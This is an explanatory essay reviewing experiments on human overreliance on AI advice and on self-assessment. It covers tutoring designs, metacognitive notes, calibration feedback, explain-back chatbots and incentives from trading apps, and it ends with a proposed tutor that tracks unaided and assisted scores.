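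When the researchers described the same path in words ("left, up, right" and so on), people accepted as many wrong answers as they did with no explanation, because following the words through the maze took too much effort. Fifteen people saw a path that turned blue wherever the AI had crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong answer. The group was small, but the result suggests that people don't blindly follow an AI when they can see its mistake at a glance. In another experiment, raising the bonus for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

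In these mazes, every wrong answer came with a visibly wrong explanation, which often isn't true of real questions. A chatbot's mistaken argument may contain no obvious error, or the error may be deep in the text, so its explanations are often more like the written directions than the highlighted path. Citations make checking easier only for users who open them, and the doctors who saw supporting citations became more willing to accept wrong answers as well as right ones.

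### The same idea with language models

Those experiments used simulated AI systems and are several years old. Newer tests with language models have had mixed results. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared ways to get people to rely on a language model when they should and not otherwise. *Designing Against Deskilling* cites their work to show that reducing overreliance is easier than producing the right amount of reliance, and Colombatto and colleagues cite it as an example of remedies that backfire or push people into rejecting good advice.

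This is the same trade-off as in the meal experiment. It also appeared when an AI search engine hedged its answers at random and people rejected some right answers along with the wrong ones. Payment and immediate marking worked better in Shaw and Nave's study, doubling the share of a chatbot's wrong answers that people rejected, although people still accepted most of them.

Making users ask for advice, for example with a "show me the answer" button, can't be counted on to improve self-assessment, because the evidence conflicts. In Colombatto and colleagues' first study, people chose whether to see the AI's plan for an event, and confidence followed accuracy less closely among those who asked for it. In their second study, the researchers randomly assigned advice, and receiving it had no such effect. They conclude that the decision to rely on advice weakens self-assessment, rather than the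 advice itself, but people who ask for help may also have been worse judges of their own plans to begin with. Fisher and Oppenheimer, by contrast, found better calibration when people had to choose to get help.

### Changing how much work people hand over

A student who copies an assistant's answers can lose practice even if they are all right. Designs that address this try to change how much of the work she hands over.

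One approach is to make the assistant withhold answers. Koch summarizes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students whose tutor withheld answers did 127% better than the control group during practice and largely avoided the later loss that the basic tutor caused. *Designing Against Deskilling* reports that students who had used the basic tutor did not recognize that they had fallen behind. This is close to a real illusion of competence. Protecting students' skills is one way to prevent it, because students who have not fallen behind have no decline to overlook. But withholding answers can discourage weaker students, and others may get the answers from an unrestricted assistant.

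*Designing Against Deskilling* tested a way to reduce copying while leaving the answers available. In August 2026, 704 adults in the UK practised ten fraction arithmetic problems and then took a six-question test without AI. One group practised without AI. The other four groups had an assistant that explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only when asked.

After each problem, people in two of these groups read a short note that a language model had written from the record of their conversation with the assistant. The note described what the person had asked for and how much of the working she had done herself, and it suggested something to notice on the next problem. This is metacognitive feedback, which is meant to help people monitor their own thinking. The researchers also tried a points system, alone and together with the notes. A correct answer earned 10 points if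 the person had used no AI or had asked only for guidance, 5 if she had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 for the full answer.

| | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Score on the unaided test | Underestimation of that score, in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% | 0.93 |
| AI only | 18% | 62% | 0.53 |
| AI and notes | 13% | 67% | 0.60 |
| AI and points | 15% | 58% | 0.68 |
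| AI, notes and points | 10% | 64% | 0.55 |

The notes reduced copying and raised test scores, each by about 5 percentage points. The evidence is moderate. The researchers had said in advance that they would test only for effects in the direction they expected, and with the usual two-sided test both results would just miss statistical significance (p = 0.052 and 0.060). People who read the notes also did about as well on the test as people who had practised without AI, so the notes at best prevented a loss.

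About 38% of people who received only the notes asked for at least one full answer, about the same share as among people without notes. But after asking for the full answer to one problem, people with notes asked for the next one too 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without notes.

None of this made people reliably better at judging themselves. Neither the underestimates nor discrimination differed reliably between the groups, and the average area under the curve was between 0.70 and 0.76 in all of them. The difference in prediction error between the notes and AI alone was 0.07 of a question (95% confidence interval about −0.32 to +0.46), so an improvement of more than a third of a question is unlikely. The result for discrimination is less informative because each person answered only six questions, and the researchers had to exclude the 303 people who got all of them right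 or all of them wrong.

The notes were poorly suited to improving self-assessment. The researchers had instructed the model never to mention whether an answer was right, so someone could learn from a note that she had left most of the working to the assistant, but not that she was bad at dividing fractions. Everyone, with or without notes, saw the correct solution after each practice problem. Because people already underestimated themselves, a design that only made them doubt themselves would have made their predictions worse.

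*PAUSE* (Alam, 2026) describes a free online questionnaire for people who want to check their own habits. It asks how often they have recently let AI do their reasoning, creative work, learning or communication, and scores each area from 0 to 100. Alam presents no evidence that the scores are reliable or valid. They depend mostly on what people report, and some of the Middlebury students did not report that AI had drafted text for them. Notes based on the conversation itself avoid that problem, but they require the assistant to keep a record.

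### What trading apps show about rewards

The points in the fractions experiment made people use the assistant less often, but did not reliably reduce requests for full answers or improve test scores. Financial regulators have instead tested rewards that encourage people to do more.

In a randomized trial published in 2022, the Ontario Securities Commission, a Canadian regulator, had people invest imaginary money in a simulated trading app. Those who earned points for buying and selling made 39% more trades than those who did not, although the points were worth almost nothing. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority ran a similar trial, published in 2024, in which push notifications and prize draws each increased the number of trades by more than 10%.

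Because the trials randomly assigned users to versions of the app, they show that small interface features caused extra trading. Barber and Odean could not rule out that investors who went online would have traded more anyway. But the features in the trials rewarded or prompted trading, and an investor can respond to a prize draw without thinking she is more skilled. Trading would presumably fall again if an app removed the rewards, but neither the rise nor the fall would be good evidence of a change in how users judged their own skill.

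### Showing people how accurate their confidence is

In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma and colleagues (2024) tried to correct people's confidence directly. Participants read a short profile of a person, with details such as age, education and occupation. They then predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%.

The researchers scored calibration in a stricter way than by subtracting total accuracy from average confidence. They grouped each person's answers by confidence and looked for a mismatch within each group:

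calibration error = average over the groups of |confidence − percentage correct|, weighted by the number of answers in each group

Suppose someone is 90% sure of ten answers and 60% sure of another ten, and gets seven right in each set. Her average confidence is 75% and her accuracy is 70%, so she looks only 5 points overconfident. But she was 20 points overconfident on the first set and 10 points underconfident on the second, so her calibration error is (20 + 10) ÷ 2 = 15 points. These errors matter when she decides whether to overrule an assistant on a particular question.

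In a first study with 94 people, those with larger calibration errors made more mistakes of both kinds with an AI, accepting more of its wrong answers and rejecting more of its right ones. The second study tested three remedies on 241 people who worked without AI:

- Some had to name features of the profile that pointed to the opposite answer, and the likeliest reason they might be wrong, before they stated their confidence.
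- Some could bet up to ten coins on each prediction, which the researchers later exchanged for a small bonus.
- Some first did 20 extra predictions with feedback. After each one they saw the right answer and whether they had been overconfident or underconfident, and at the end they saw a chart of their confidence against their accuracy.

Considering the opposite and getting feedback both lowered calibration error compared with a control group, but betting did not. Small sums may be too weak an incentive, which would fit the law-school experiment, where a bonus for accurate guesses did not prevent large overestimates.

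Considering the opposite was the most tiring, and participants tended to like it least. Feedback was no less pleasant than the control version, but it took 20 extra predictions and can work only where someone already knows the right answers.

People could not tell that their confidence had become more accurate. The control group's confidence was the least accurate, yet people in that group were more likely than those in the two successful groups to say their confidence had been appropriate. Developers who ask users whether a feature has improved their self-assessment would therefore get the wrong answer.

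It is less clear that the feedback on confidence caused the improvement. All three remedies also made people's predictions more accurate, and an overconfident person who gets more questions right becomes better calibrated even if her confidence stays the same. The feedback group had also practised on 20 extra profiles and seen the answers, while the control group had not. Adding a control group that did the same practice and saw the answers, but got no feedback on its confidence, would test whether that feedback helped.

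In the third study, 117 people made a prediction, saw an AI's prediction and its confidence, and then made a final decision. Half had been through the feedback session. This half's confidence in their own first predictions was again better calibrated, and when they disagreed with the AI, they more often chose whichever prediction had the higher confidence. Overall, they agreed with the AI about as often as the others did. This is what one would hope for from better self-knowledge, since people chose more carefully when to defer without becoming generally more trusting or suspicious.

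Of the designs tested so far, this one comes closest to fixing Ana's error, because it corrects people's confidence in their own unaided answers. But the task was narrow, the AI was a simple statistical model, and people applied what they had learned only minutes later, to the same kind of question. Someone who learns how well she guesses incomes may be no better at judging the quality of her essays.

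### Explaining an answer back

People who have just read a clear explanation may feel they understand it until they have to repeat it. In Aalto University's press release on the law-school experiments, Daniela da Silva Fernandes suggests that an AI could ask users to explain their reasoning further, to make them face their illusion of knowledge. Her colleague Robin Welsch suggests requiring several prompts per question. Their experiments did not test either idea.

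In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) gave each of 85 people, most of them students, one of four chatbots. The first was an ordinary chatbot that gave full answers. The second asked users to explain its answer in their own words and then corrected them. The third presented counterarguments and common misconceptions, and the fourth used hints to lead users through a problem. Participants used their chatbot to learn an academic concept and to solve a puzzle about weighing coins. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered a question that a researcher marked.

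On the concept, users of the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 and scored 1.90 out of 3. Those who had to explain it back rated themselves at 4.32 and scored 2.36. If we stretch both scales to run from 0 to 100, the results are

| | Rated understanding | Marked understanding | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 91 | 63 | 28 |
| Explaining back | 83 | 79 | 4 |

Explaining back appears to have made the gap between people's self-ratings and their marks much smaller. About two-thirds of the change seems to come from higher marks rather than lower self-ratings, which would mean that self-assessments became more accurate mainly because people performed better.

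These results are weak evidence, however. A rating of 4 out of 5 for understanding doesn't predict a particular mark, so the size of the gap depends on how one converts between the two scales. Eleftheriou and colleagues compared the averages but did not test whether the gap differed between the groups, and with about 21 people in each group, the difference in marks on the concept could be due to chance. The ordinary chatbot also gave longer answers and lacked the summaries and quizzes that the other three offered, so explaining back was not the only difference.

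Guided hints had the clearest effect on learning. On the coin puzzle, people with hints scored about 45% higher than those with the ordinary chatbot, a statistically reliable difference. But the group that explained things back had the self-ratings closest to its marks.

The experiment also shows how easily people avoid extra thinking. Users of the chatbot with counterarguments saw an average of about 2.5 short quizzes per task and answered 0.8. Some users of the explaining version did not realize that they were meant to provide the explanation it requested. A designer can make such steps compulsory, but some users will then switch to a chatbot without them.

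*Beyond Access* (2026) reports similar exploratory results from a small study in a single university statistics course. Students with a guided language model were most often well calibrated, and their self-assessments followed their results most closely. Students without a language model tended to be overconfident, while those with unrestricted access tended to be underconfident, the opposite of what one would expect if easy access to AI inflated self-assessments.

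### Predicting a score and working unaided

Asking users to predict their scores does little by itself. Participants in the law-school experiments made predictions that were far off, and they weren't told this during the session. People need to see the result beside the prediction. Participants in Ma and colleagues' experiment saw both for every answer in the feedback session, and immediate feedback also helped somewhat in Li and colleagues' experiment with a confident AI.

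Koch recommends making users commit to a prediction before they see the AI's reasoning, so that they can compare the two. He cites von Zahn and colleagues (2025), who found that explanations showing how the model's reasoning differs from a person's own can improve people's knowledge of their abilities and their decisions about what to delegate. In the search-engine experiments, writing an answer first also lowered people's opinion of their memory, although it was unclear whether that made them more accurate or only more modest.

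The most direct remedy is to have people do some of the work without AI. At Middlebury College, students who had studied with AI and then taken a test without it estimated its effect on them almost exactly. But they did this only once, and the researchers had designed the test to measure learning, not to improve self-knowledge. None of these experiments regularly had chatbot users answer questions unaided, showed them their results, and compared their later self-estimates with those of users who had only the chatbot.

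### The designs compared

| What the user does | What researchers measured | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers first, asks for advice or waits for it (Buçinca and colleagues) | Acceptance of wrong advice | Fell from 64% to 48%, with no gain in overall accuracy | Up to 30 seconds per question; users found it more complex |
| Checks a highlighted path (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Acceptance of wrong advice | Fell on the hardest mazes only | Needs explanations in which mistakes are visible |
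| Reads notes on her own use of AI (*Designing Against Deskilling*) | Requests for full answers, unaided score, self-assessment | Fewer requests and higher scores, but no better self-assessment | A screen to read after every problem |
| Earns fewer points for more help (*Designing Against Deskilling*) | The same | Less use of the assistant, with no reliable change in the rest | More effort than with notes |
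| Considers why she may be wrong (Ma and colleagues) | Calibration without AI | Improved | Tiring |
| Sees answers and a record of her confidence (Ma and colleagues) | Calibration without AI, and whom she follows when she disagrees with an AI | Both improved | 20 extra questions with known answers |
| Explains the answer back (Eleftheriou and colleagues) | Rated and marked understanding | Averages were closer, but nobody tested the difference | Users may skip it or misread the request |

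The designs that improved self-assessment either gave people evidence about their own answers or made them look for it. Designs that only slowed people down or changed how they used the assistant have not been shown to improve self-assessment, partly because researchers rarely measured it.

### A tutor that keeps separate scores

A tutoring assistant could combine several of these designs. Suppose Ana is taking a statistics course and does 20 practice problems a week.

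On 15 of them, she can use the assistant. It responds only after she writes a first answer and says how sure she is of it. It starts with a hint and gives the full solution if she asks. If she asks for full solutions several times in a row, she sees a short note about it.

She does the other five alone, after predicting how many she will get right. The assistant marks them and updates a running record of three scores: hers alone, hers with the assistant, and what the assistant would have got without her. Her guess appears beside each score. Ana would see that she overrates her own work, and someone like Ben would see that he overrates the assistant.

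The record would need time to become informative. Ana thinks she can get 60% of such problems right alone and really gets 50%. After four weeks she has done 20 problems unaided, on which she expects 12 right answers and will get about 10. But chance alone typically moves a score like this by

√(20 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 2.2 answers

so she could easily get 12 and conclude that she had been right all along. After 16 weeks she has done 80, expects 48 and will get about 40, with a typical chance variation of 4.5. The error is then becoming hard to dismiss, although by that time she should also have learned some statistics. A tutor that displayed a confident verdict after the first five questions would be replacing one illusion with another. It could shorten the wait by using her confidence in each answer as well as her totals, since 20 answers contain more information than one score.

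Experiments support some parts of the design. Asking people to answer first makes them less likely to accept wrong advice, and notes seem to reduce copying. Marking people's answers and recording their confidence improves calibration on a simple task, but that result comes from work without a language model. Nobody has tested the parts together, and they may interfere with one another. For example, a student who has to answer every problem first may type anything just to move on, and her recorded confidence would then be meaningless.

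The three-line record is also untested, as is the assumption that a student who learns her unaided score will use the assistant more sensibly the following month or in another subject. A university could test this by randomly giving half of a class the tutor with the record and the other half the tutor without it, keeping everything else the same, and having all the students predict their marks on an exam without AI. It should also count how many students quietly switch to another chatbot.

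An investment assistant would have a harder job, because the market marks people's answers very badly. Suppose an investor believes that she beats the market by 2 percentage points a year, though she only matches it, and that luck moves her yearly result by about 10 points either way. Her average result would need

(2 × 10 ÷ 2)² = 100 years

before her imagined advantage was twice the typical effect of luck. Showing her last year's return would be worse than useless if the year happened to be a good one. The assistant could instead ask her questions that have answers, such as what her trades cost her last year or how much of her money depends on one industry, and have her guess before it shows her the figure. It could also keep a record of how the shares she bought against its advice did compared with the ones she sold, and say plainly how many years that record needs.
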